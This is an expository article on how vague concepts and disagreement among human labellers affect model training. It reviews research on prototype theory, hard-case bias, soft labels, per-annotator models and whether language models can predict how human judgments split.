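| Is a pumpkin a fruit? | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Is a leech an insect? | 13 | 17 | 3 |

If everyone had been guessing, about 15 people would have changed their answer to each question. Answers about strokes were not much more stable than that, while most people kept their answer about leeches. The three splits look nearly the same in a single round of labels, but only the leech split comes mainly from lasting differences between people. That disagreement may not involve vagueness, since biologists don't class leeches as insects.

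People also differ over which members of a category are typical. In research that Hampton describes, one student's typicality ratings correlated at only 0.50 with another's. A student's own ratings correlated at 0.92 after an hour and 0.76 after a month. People's judgments therefore drift, but they still agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with other people's.

These differences follow a pattern that a model could learn. Hampton found that for most categories, a larger share of people included items with higher average typicality ratings. He explains this with prototype theory, in which a concept is a set of weighted features and a threshold. Chess has some features of a typical sport, such as competition, but lacks others, such as physical exertion, so it falls near the threshold. People who weight the features slightly differently will disagree about chess while agreeing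 about football.

There are exceptions, mostly among animals. People rated whales as quite typical of fish but were unlikely to classify them as fish. A model that learned only from surface resemblance would misclassify whales, even though their labels are fairly clear.

### Convex concepts

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gives a reason why vague boundaries may do little to hinder learning. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he treats items as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as height, hue or brightness. He proposes that natural concepts are convex regions of this space, which means that every point between two members of a concept also belongs to it. A learner who knows this, and knows that men of 188 and 200 cm are tall, can conclude that a man of 194 cm is tall without having seen anyone of that height.

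Assigning each item to the nearest prototype produces convex regions. Suppose someone's typical short man is 165 cm and their typical tall man is 195 cm. The line between short and tall is then halfway, at 180 cm. If another person's prototypes each differ from these by at most 4 cm, their line will also be within 4 cm of 180, so the two people can disagree only about men between 176 and 184 cm. Similarly, a learner who has seen only clear examples of short and tall men can put the line in roughly the right place.

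People seem to find this kind of learning easy. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, describes a 1968 experiment by Posner and Keele, who made two random patterns of nine dots and taught people to sort distorted copies by which original they resembled. People later classified the originals easily, even if they had never seen them.

People have trouble discovering a rule such as "has at least two of these three features". Yet the rule is simple in prototype theory: each feature has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 2. Hampton notes that such concepts are in effect linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models in machine learning. So people's difficulty in stating a rule is poor evidence that a model will struggle to learn it.

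Convexity depends on choosing the right dimensions. A space based on shape and habitat would place whales among the fish, but including anatomy and ancestry would place them with other mammals. With the right dimensions, a concept can have a clear centre and a blurred edge. The alignment researcher John Wentworth relies on the same idea when he replies that clusters need no sharp edges. This does not help when people disagree about which dimensions should count, as they often do with "fair".

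### Vague words in language models

Language models already have to act on vague words, such as when a user asks to increase a budget "slightly". Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, turns such words into numbers. Over 6,620 runs, Tabach told it to increase the share of time architects spend on innovation, using one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically" to describe the size of the increase. When asked for exact numbers instead, the model set them correctly.

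When the model was not given the current share, it broadly followed Tabach's ranking of the words, with a rank correlation of 0.845. But it produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both led to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model processed it as a request for restraint.

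When the instruction included the current share, that share usually affected the result more than the word did. When the current share was 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. At 50%, the gap was 5 points, and at 75% all ten words typically led to 80%. A contextualist would expect some narrowing of the gap, since a high share leaves less room for an increase. But a user who wrote "drastically" would probably not expect the same result as one who wrote "slightly". At 89%, the model often made no change, especially in response to some of the stronger words.

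Haiku seems to have learned the rough order of these words but lost many of the finer distinctions. But Tabach chose the ranking himself and did not test it on people, who might also treat "somewhat" and "mildly" as the same. He plans to survey people about the same ten words, which could show whether the model merges the words that people find hard to rank.

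## How models handle the cases that divide people

Labelled datasets usually mix clear cases with hard cases, on which labellers disagree. If an engineer trains a comment filter on hard cases, for example, the unreliable labels might make it worse at judging clear comments too. And even a filter that judges clear comments well might misjudge the hard ones.

### Coin flips in one corner of the data

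In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) propose that everyone gives the same label to an easy item, but each labeller flips a coin on a hard one. If both labels are equally common among easy and hard items, kappa estimates the share of items that are easy, because it subtracts the agreement that coin flips would produce.

If annotators label hard items by coin flip, they will agree on some of them by chance, and those items will look easy. Suppose two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8. Two coins match half the time, so the 100 disagreements suggest about 200 hard items, and about 100 of the 900 agreed labels (11%) are luck. Five coins rarely all match, so a larger panel can produce a cleaner set of agreed labels despite a lower kappa. If five people label 1,000 items in the same way and all agree on 660, kappa is about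 0.64, but only about 3.5% of the agreed labels are luck.

Hard items probably cluster, unlike random mistakes, because features such as sarcasm make them hard. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) calls the resulting damage hard-case bias, defined as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data.

This bias shrinks as data accumulate if the learner picks whichever boundary makes the fewest errors. In the worst case they construct, the hard items lie in a band on the "yes" side of the correct boundary, with a few easy items between the band and the boundary. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 examples are hard and are labeled by fair coin flips. About 750 would get each label, but a surplus of 77 noes over yeses (two standard deviations) is quite possible. The learner could then reduce its errors by moving the boundary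 past the band, as long as this misclassified fewer than 77 easy items, or about 0.9% of them. The surplus grows only with the square root of the number of examples, so with a million examples the worst case is about 0.09% of the easy items.

Finding that boundary is often impractical, so real programs take shortcuts. One that was popular in language processing at the time, the voted perceptron, goes through the examples one by one and moves its boundary whenever it gets one wrong. All the boundaries it has used then vote on each new item. This method does worst when the hard items lie far on the "yes" side of the boundary. About half of them are labeled "no", and each of these moves the boundary far from where it should be.

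Beigman and Beigman Klebanov analyse a simplified version in which the boundary moves to the location of each misclassified item. Suppose 7.5% of all examples are hard items labelled "no", and 5% are easy "yes" items in a strip next to the correct boundary. Hard items repeatedly move the boundary out past the strip, and only items in the strip bring it back, so it is too far out 7.5/(7.5 + 5), or 60%, of the time. Most of the votes on items in the strip are therefore wrong, and the program misclassifies about 6% of easy items however much data it has.

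### Old words and new words

In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) looked for this bias in real labels. Students read ten texts and marked whether each word, on its first appearance, was related to an earlier word ("old") or not ("new"). The researchers kept the labels of 20 students, whose agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.45. A little over half of the words counted as easy, meaning that at most two or at least 17 of the 20 students called them old. The rest counted as hard, except for a small group with nearly even splits.

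They trained a linear classifier on different mixtures, with 25 random divisions into training and test words:

| Training words | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and nearly even splits (labelled by coin flip) | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Easy and a sample of 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

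Adding the hard words to the training data lowered scores on easy words by 1.7 percentage points and raised scores on hard ones by 1.1. The classifier learned almost nothing from hard words alone. In 24 of the 25 runs it classified every word as new, so its scores are roughly what it would get by always giving that answer. None of the mixtures did much better than that on hard words.

The classifier's only inputs for each word were how strongly newspaper text linked it to earlier words and how strongly WordNet, a database of word meanings, did. In one text, "deck" meant an observation deck, and most students sensibly called it new, but WordNet linked it to "buy" through rare senses to do with drugs and bribery. After training on such cases, the classifier gave less weight to WordNet, and so it missed more easy old words like "stall", whose link to "market" showed up mainly in WordNet. The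 share of easy old words it found fell from 53% to 42%.

The classifier had only those two numbers, so it could not distinguish a far-fetched rare meaning from an apt one and had to treat "deck" and "stall" alike. A model that can read the whole text doesn't have to treat the two words alike, so the experiment is better evidence about simple classifiers than about language models.

### A pretrained model and divided tweets

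A later study used BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers judged whether each was offensive, and the researchers removed workers who did badly on test tweets. They then trained BERT on sets of 900 tweets with different levels of agreement:

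| Training tweets | Overall F1 |
|---|---|
| 900 unanimous | 0.746 |
| 900 split 3–2 | 0.639 |
| 900 unanimous and 900 split 4–1 | 0.755 |
| 900 unanimous and 900 split 3–2 | 0.723 |
| The same 1,800, with random labels on the 3–2 tweets | 0.684 |

Adding back the tweets that people disagreed on most did some harm, though the overall scores don't show how much of it was on clear tweets. Replacing the labels on the disputed tweets with random ones made the results worse, so the original labels still contained some information.

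Unreliable labels could explain most of this. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive, a panel that splits 3–2 over it will label it not offensive 40% of the time. With random mistakes at that rate, a learner needs about 25 times as many labels as it would with perfect ones, so 900 divided tweets were probably far too few. On tweets that split 3–2, BERT scored 0.567 after training on other 3–2 tweets and did nearly as well, at 0.552, after training on unanimous ones.

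### Difficult questions with settled answers

Some questions are hard for people even though they have a definite answer, and models can learn to answer these from easier ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models trained on easy and hard questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. They tested both on hard questions and measured how much of the benefit of hard training the easy training provided:

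gap recovered = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

If an untrained model scores 50% on a hard test, a model trained on hard questions scores 60%, and one trained on easy questions scores 58%, easy training recovers 80% of the gap. For Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, easy training usually recovered between 70% and 100%, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. Examples helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

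When 20% of the labels on hard science questions were wrong, compared with 10% on easy ones, models scored higher on hard questions after training on easy questions than after training on hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They rated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, sorted the questions into ten levels, and trained on one level at a time. Training mostly helped on neighbouring levels and sometimes made models worse on distant ones. These ratings had little to do with how hard people found the questions, so many of the "hard" questions in the earlier study may have been easy for the models.

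The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy graph problems helped with harder ones under every method tested except ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Hard examples can even be more useful for training than easy ones if their labels are good. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation model got 78.7% of specialist terms right after training on easy examples and 89.9% after training on the same number of hard ones. All the examples had passed the same quality checks. So difficulty alone doesn't seem to spoil training. The problems in the word and tweet experiments more likely came from labels that another panel might have reversed, and from classifiers that had too little information about each item.

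### Fourteen political concepts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean's study is the most direct test of how today's language models treat cases that divide people. They took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per concept. The three researchers and 13 language models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), labelled the same texts. Agreement among the researchers ranged from an alpha of 0.869 for negative campaigning to −0.022, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric.

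The researchers divided the concepts into two groups of seven by how well people agreed on them. To find texts that split opinion, they set aside one of the three people at a time. A text counted as clear if the other two agreed and as ambiguous if they didn't. The researchers then compared the models with the person they had set aside.

| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
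| Average alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and each model except Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models matched the person set aside, clear texts | 89% | 81% |
| Models matched the person set aside, ambiguous texts | 66% | 65% |
| Two random models differed, people unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Two random models differed, people split | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Models agreed less with people and with one another on cases where people disagreed more. For most models, small changes in the prompt were also more likely to change the answer on these cases.

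### What a two-to-one split can reveal

Part of the fall from 89% to 66% on ambiguous texts results from the method. With three people and two labels, the person set aside must agree with one of the other two whenever those two disagree, so their label on an ambiguous text is always the majority label. The 66% is therefore how often models matched a two-to-one majority. There is no human score to compare it with, because the person set aside is in the majority by definition.

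We can still work out how well a perfect model would do. Suppose a share p of the population would answer yes to a text. Three random people give two yeses and a no with probability 3p²(1 − p), and one yes and two noes with probability 3p(1 − p)². Among panels that split, the majority therefore says yes with probability

3p²(1 − p) / (3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²) = p

If 70% of the population would say yes to a text whose three labels split two to one, a model that always gives the popular answer has a 70% chance of matching the majority label, while a fourth person has only a 58% chance. A score of 66% could therefore come from a perfect model on texts where about two-thirds of the population agree, or from a mediocre model on texts where more people agree. With three labels per text, we can't tell which.

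The "clear" texts also include some that divided people. When the person set aside is the dissenter, the other two agree, so the text counts as clear and models lose a point for siding with the majority. Judging from the published agreement rates, this happened in roughly 7% of the clear comparisons in the first group. If we correct for this, models probably matched about 93% of the unanimous labels in that group and about 90% in the other.

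So disagreement among people predicts where a model will differ from a particular person, but it doesn't show that models have learned the concepts worse than people have. On the seven concepts with low human agreement, every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the three people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. The models hadn't trained on these labels, so the study doesn't test the effect of training on divided labels.

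Each concept had only 100 texts, so the concepts with high agreement had few texts that divided the labellers. The labellers also wrote the paper and knew what they hoped to find. They compared their labels with those of the original coders for three concepts and those of subject experts for two others, and found no systematic sign that their own were unusual. GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks and was one of the models tested, which might have made the instructions easier for models to follow. However, the main results held for three further papers with their own detailed codebooks.

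### Other evidence on where models go wrong

Models trained on people's labels also do worse where people disagree. Leonardelli and colleagues collected new labels for part of the test set from a 2020 competition in detecting offensive tweets. Across 81 competing systems, the average F1 was 0.915 on tweets where the labelers were unanimous and 0.656 where they split 3–2. Labelers were unanimous on about three-quarters of the tweets, which helps explain why most systems scored above 0.9 overall. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) presents a way to train language models on ambiguous labels. On a set of sentence pairs, the method's F1 was 32% lower for the most ambiguous items than for the least ambiguous, and a competing method's was 40% lower.

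In *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation*, Wu (2026) found almost no link between which lines of text were hard for people and which were hard for a model. Two people and GPT-5.4 labeled 300 lines of Chinese text for 14 linguistic features. The difficulty of a feature for people correlated strongly with its difficulty for the model (0.881), but the same correlation for individual lines was only 0.016.

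The way Wu scored the model may partly explain this result. Wu counted the model's answers only where the two people eventually agreed, which left out the most stubborn disagreements. Each line's score also combined many features, so people might disagree about one feature of a line while the model got a different one wrong. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that models make errors on the same items people disagree about just because both have trouble with the same tasks.

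Some evidence also suggests that models do worse than experts on hard items. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing which WordNet meaning a word has in a sentence, and the best ones got about 95% right. Three professional lexicographers who reviewed the hardest items agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.537), but the leading model they were compared with still did significantly worse on these fine distinctions.

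### Disagreement among models as a warning

If models tend to disagree where people do, researchers could use several models to find ambiguous items without paying a panel to read everything. How well this works seems to depend on the models. Leonardelli and colleagues trained five versions of BERT on slightly different data and report a correlation of 0.51 between the classifiers' judgments and people's. Their published counts reproduce this figure only if the correlation includes the label ("offensive" or "inoffensive") as well as the level of agreement. For the level of agreement alone, the correlation is about 0.16. People split 3–2 on 34% of the tweets where the five classifiers also split 3–2, and on 21% of those where the classifiers were unanimous.

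Those five classifiers were close copies of each other. Nakamura and colleagues' models came from several companies, and they disagreed far more on divided texts than on unanimous ones. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different companies gave much more varied answers than models from the same company. Telling a model to imitate particular experts produced little variety.

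Agreement among models is weaker evidence, since they can make the same mistake. All five versions of BERT labeled 144 tweets offensive, though every crowd worker considered them harmless.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some items have no clear answer. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 texts clearly count as moral rhetoric and another 100 are ambiguous. The share of moral rhetoric is then between 30% and 40%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous texts. Because disagreement among models is an imperfect guide to which texts are ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample for ambiguity and using the results to adjust the range. Overlooking ambiguous texts would make the range too narrow.

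### Rewriting the codebook

When instructions cause the disagreement, better ones should help models as well as people. Nakamura and colleagues' revised codebook raised their agreement with one another to 0.64. It also brought several recent models' agreement with the three people to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the new version, perhaps because it was longer and more complex. This tested only one concept, but it is stronger evidence than the comparison across texts because only the instructions changed.

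He and colleagues used disagreement among six models to decide which parts of a codebook needed work. Two education experts were classifying what tutors do in online lessons, with 30 possible labels. The models first labelled thousands of remarks with an early codebook. The experts then took 120 remarks on which the models disagreed, labelled them and explained their reasons. Another model used these explanations to revise the codebook.

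| Codebook | Models' accuracy against expert labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without the experts | 53.1% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Revised by a model using the experts' explanations | 64.9% |

The models' disagreement showed where the codebook was unclear, but without the experts' explanations, a model could only guess how they would label those cases. The explanations produced the largest gains on the labels that had divided the models most. The experts spent only about three hours each on the 120 remarks, but they had already finished six months on the project and had assigned the test labels themselves. Other experts might need longer to produce equally useful explanations.

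Another remedy is to use fewer categories. Philippov and colleagues merged closely related word meanings in four ways, and each time both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. In three of the four versions, a top model's performance was statistically equivalent to the experts'. Some of this gain is automatic, because merging two meanings removes any disagreement over which one applies.

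A definition can therefore raise agreement while failing to capture the concept. Nakamura and colleagues point out that counting a keyword is easy to repeat but usually misses much of what researchers want to measure. A codebook could define moral rhetoric as any sentence that contains the word "moral". People would hardly ever disagree, and a model could follow the rule perfectly, but the rule would exclude the sentence about the safety net without anyone having decided whether that sentence is moral rhetoric.

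## Learning the spread of human judgments

Researchers can leave the disagreement in the data and train a model to predict the distribution of labels, instead of rewriting a codebook until labellers agree.

### A 60–40 split in numbers

Suppose ten people label a comment, and six call it offensive. Most datasets would record only the majority label, "offensive", while a soft label records 0.6. Cross-entropy can use the soft label directly by weighting the penalty for each possible label by the share of people who chose it. If q is the model's probability for "offensive", then:

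penalty = −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q)

Compare a confident model, which gives the comment a probability of 0.95, with one that gives it 0.6:

| | Confident model (0.95) | Matching model (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty against the majority label | 0.07 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Penalty against the soft label | 1.77 bits | 0.97 bits |

Training on majority labels therefore pushes a model away from 0.6 and towards certainty, while training on soft labels pushes it towards 0.6, where the penalty is lowest. Training on the ten labels one at a time has the same effect as soft labels on average, since six of them contribute −log₂ q and four contribute −log₂(1 − q). So the yes-or-no answers preserve the information about disagreement until someone reduces them to a majority vote.

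A standard check on a model's confidence can miss human disagreement. A model is usually called calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that if "right" means matching the majority, a model that gives the majority answer with 100% confidence on a 60–40 item has no calibration error, even though four in ten people disagree with that answer.

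### One output for each labeller

A model can also predict what each labeller would say and then count the answers. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with BERT and 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, about three people per post. Their model had one shared network for reading the text and a small output layer, or "head", for each labeller. Training on a post adjusted the shared network and the heads of only the people who had labelled that post.

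One reason to expect this to work is that majority labels can contradict each other even when every labeller is consistent. If two posts contain the same insult and go to different panels, most of one panel may find it hateful while most of the other does not. A model trained on the majority labels then gets contradictory examples, while one trained on individual labels can learn that some people object to the insult and others don't.

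The majority vote of the 18 heads predicted the labellers' majority slightly better than a model trained on majority labels did (an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3). Eighteen separate models scored only 53.5, probably because each learned from one person's labels, and they took seven times as long to train. The version with heads did best on only two of six emotion-labelling tasks. It did best on four after the researchers left out people who had given fewer than 1,000 labels, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

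The heads were more useful for predicting disagreement. In nearly every test, the variance of their answers tracked the labellers' disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty did. But a model trained to predict the level of disagreement directly did about as well on the hate speech posts. Separate heads are therefore most useful for finding out which labellers disagree, as well as how many.

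Later results are also mixed. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) reports that a model of individual labellers did not beat an ordinary BERT model at predicting the overall level of disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) models groups of labellers who tend to agree, which worked better than using majority labels or one model per person. Grouping gives each part of the model more labels to learn from, which may help with the shortage of labels that hurt the emotion models.

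### Disagreement that persists

Learning a distribution makes sense only if another group of people would split in a similar way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on pairs of sentences. They asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

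If people's ratings differed only by random error around one answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. One curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster, and the model that allowed several curves generally predicted the held-back ratings better. For instance, people split over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

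Giving people more context did not resolve such splits. In a second experiment, raters saw single words, sentences or a paragraph, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase. But fatigue should spread the ratings out without creating separate clusters, and the evidence for separate clusters was about twice as strong with sentences or paragraphs as with single words. Many of these disagreements therefore don't seem to come from missing information.

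BERT did not learn this spread from ordinary training. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski looked only at sentence pairs where BERT's top answer matched both the original label and the majority of the new judgments. The cross-entropy between its probabilities and people's answers was still 0.37, when chance variation would have produced about 0.03. BERT's confidence also depended more on the dataset than on the sentences. It spread its probability across labels for nearly every pair from one dataset, but put most of it on a single label for most pairs from another.

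Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples. The best models of the time were almost perfect on examples with high agreement and barely better than guessing on those with low agreement. The models also failed to reproduce the label distributions. If people split 60–40 between two labels, a panel of 100 will favour the more popular one about 97% of the time, so sampling error in the panel is unlikely to explain the near-chance scores.

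### Training on the spread

Image classifiers can learn the distribution of human judgments if they are trained on labels that record it. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, created CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each. They trained eight kinds of network on the share of people who chose each label, and compared them with the same kinds of network trained on one official label per image.

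| | Official labels | People's label shares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar images | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on the least similar images | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy on similar images | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy on the least similar images | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The least similar images included kinds of animal the networks had not trained on, such as zebras, which counted as horses. Soft labels helped most on these images, though accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Cross-entropy improved more because the networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong. These networks were also more resistant to images altered to cause mistakes.

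A soft label may help with unfamiliar images because it contains information about similarity. If some people take a blurry cat for a dog and nobody takes it for a truck, the network can learn from the label that this image is more like a dog than a truck. Training on the official label "cat" penalizes both mistakes equally.

In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank argued that disagreement often reflects real differences in interpretation, and that researchers should account for it in their data, models and tests. She calls this "human label variation". *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Plank co-wrote, defines the term as plausible differences in how people label the same item. This definition excludes labeling mistakes, but the raw share of people who chose each label includes them.

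### Sixty ways to ask a language model

Few organizations can collect 50 labels per item, so it would be useful if a language model could predict how people's judgments split without them. Ni and colleagues tested this in 60 set-ups, combining five model sizes, three approaches to reasoning, two ways of getting a distribution from the model, and prompts with or without five examples. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions in online comments (positive, negative and ambiguous), and which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

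The three approaches to reasoning came from two kinds of model. Conventionally tuned models had learned from human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. They answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reason at length before answering. The family is based on training with verifiable rewards, where a model is rewarded for reaching an answer that a program can check, usually in mathematics or coding.

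Ni and colleagues measured fit in two ways. Let p be the share of people who say yes to an item and q be the model's prediction of that share.

- **Variance correlation** is the correlation, across items, between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). It is high if the model expects more disagreement where people do disagree more.
- **Distributional alignment** is the average distance between p and q, so lower is better.

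A model can do well at predicting disagreement and badly at predicting the share of people who give a particular answer. If the true shares for two items are 0.4 and 0.5 and the model predicts 0.1 and 0.2, its predictions correctly imply more disagreement over the second item, but both are 0.3 too low. If a model predicts 0.8 when the true share is 0.2, it gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority answer wrong.

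How the model was asked made a large difference. In 95% of matched comparisons, asking it what share of people would say yes gave a better variance correlation than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Counting was better for predicting the majority label. These results make sense because a model that confidently predicts a yes majority should answer yes all ten times, even if it predicts that four people in ten would disagree.

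The effect of reasoning was clearest on items where at least a third of labellers were in the minority. Averaging the published results over the five datasets and all model sizes gives these distances between the predicted and actual shares:

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Conventional model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 0.24 |
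| Model trained for verifiable answers | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The models trained for verifiable answers did better than conventional ones in only 18% of matched comparisons on these items, and longer reasoning rarely helped them. Step-by-step reasoning improved the conventional models in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. But without examples, the models trained for verifiable answers were still slightly closer to the human spread on average than conventional models that answered directly. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed, with the models trained for verifiable answers doing slightly better on distance.

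None of these distances is impressive, because a model can score well on this subset just by answering close to 0.5. The minority share on the divided items was always between a third and a half, so answering 0.5 every time would be off by at most 0.17. The models weren't told that they were seeing only divided items, though, and a constant 0.5 would do badly on a normal mixture.

### Small models with repeated labels

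Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models to predict the share of people who would say yes, using thousands of items with several labels each. This table compares the variance correlation of the better one, DeBERTa, with the best result from any of the large models on randomly chosen items:

| Task | Best large model | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotions | 0.27 | 0.34 |
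| Negative emotions | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The small model did better on four of the five tasks, even though the other column shows the best of many set-ups for each task. On the chatbot answers dataset, it learned almost nothing about which items divided people. Its predictions for the divided items were still off by only 0.11 on average, less than any large model's, probably because it predicted something near the middle for every item.

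These correlations look low partly because a few labels per item give only a rough measure of disagreement. If people were unanimous on half the items in a dataset and split 70–30 on the rest, even a model that predicted the true split on every item exactly would reach a variance correlation of only about 0.82 with five labels per item, and 0.68 with three. DeBERTa's 0.55 on hate speech may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it seems.

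### Emotions and the wrong kind of uncertainty

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between large models and a small specialist. Four of the smaller current language models labeled 2,000 online comments with 28 emotion categories, 40 times per comment. The correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of people's was between 0.20 and 0.24 for these four models and 0.47 for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on labels from the same collection of comments.

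Part of this gap may come from repeated sampling, the approach that worked badly for Ni and colleagues. A model's random variation from one answer to the next has no obvious connection with differences between people. RoBERTa may also have trained on some of the test comments. But the large models also got clear cases wrong. On comments where everyone agreed, their distance from people was 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

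Inoshita and colleagues tried to correct the models' answers afterwards, for example by adjusting how often each emotion came up. The best correction shrank the distance by up to 14%, but the corrected models still did much worse than RoBERTa.

Larger models don't necessarily predict the spread of human judgments better. Ni and colleagues found that increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of how people split. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that in content moderation, larger models were more confident than smaller ones and further from people's labels. But all the models were less certain about messages that divided people more, so they had learned something about where disagreement occurs.

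### Learning individual people

A distribution of labels doesn't show whether the same people always make up the minority. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labellers have recognizable habits, using two datasets in which four people had labelled pairs of sentences and explained every answer. In the first, which asked whether one sentence followed from another, a simple classifier identified the labeller 57% of the time from one label and explanation, against 25% by chance. From the average of 50 answers by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. The classifier probably relied partly on writing style, such as the length of the explanations.

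Chen and colleagues then trained small language models to imitate each person. One of the models chose the same label as the person 55% of the time when its prompt included 50 of that person's past answers. Training on the person's answers raised this to 64%. Further training to prefer that person's explanations to another labeller's made the model's explanations more recognizable but didn't make its labels more accurate. Much larger models did better than the small ones from prompts alone, which closed some of the gap with the trained models.

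*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a competition that compared many such methods. The two tasks were predicting the distribution of labels and predicting individual answers, for sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inferences between sentences. Fifteen teams entered, but only six attempted both tasks on all four datasets. The organizers replaced the cross-entropy score of earlier years with more intuitive distance measures. On ordered scales, for example, predicting a 4 when someone answered 5 is now penalized less than predicting a 1.

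The three best teams all predicted individual answers first and then combined them into a distribution. How much they gained depended on the dataset:

| | Always the most common answer | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Irony, error on individual answers | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Inference, error on individual answers | 34.5% | 12.4% |

The irony dataset had 506 labellers, while the same four people labelled the inference data and explained their answers. Predictions seem to be much better when there is a lot of information about each labeller, even if there are only a few labellers. Examples of a person's earlier labels helped the winning team a great deal, but demographic details hardly helped. Every labeller in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these methods would predict the answers of someone new.

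### The concept, the data or the training goal

DeBERTa predicted disagreement over hate speech and negative emotions fairly well from the text alone, so disagreement about these concepts follows a pattern that a model can learn. When a model fails to predict how people split, the concept itself could be the reason. Preferences between chatbot answers are the strongest candidate for this, but even there the best large model found some pattern.

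Texts express some concepts more openly than others. In Inoshita and colleagues' study, the models' answers correlated strongly with people's for gratitude (0.59 to 0.76) but weakly for realization (0.05 to 0.18). People usually express gratitude with words like "thanks", while someone who has just realized something may not say so. The models tended to match people better on emotions that scored higher for how clearly a comment's words reveal them (a correlation of 0.51).

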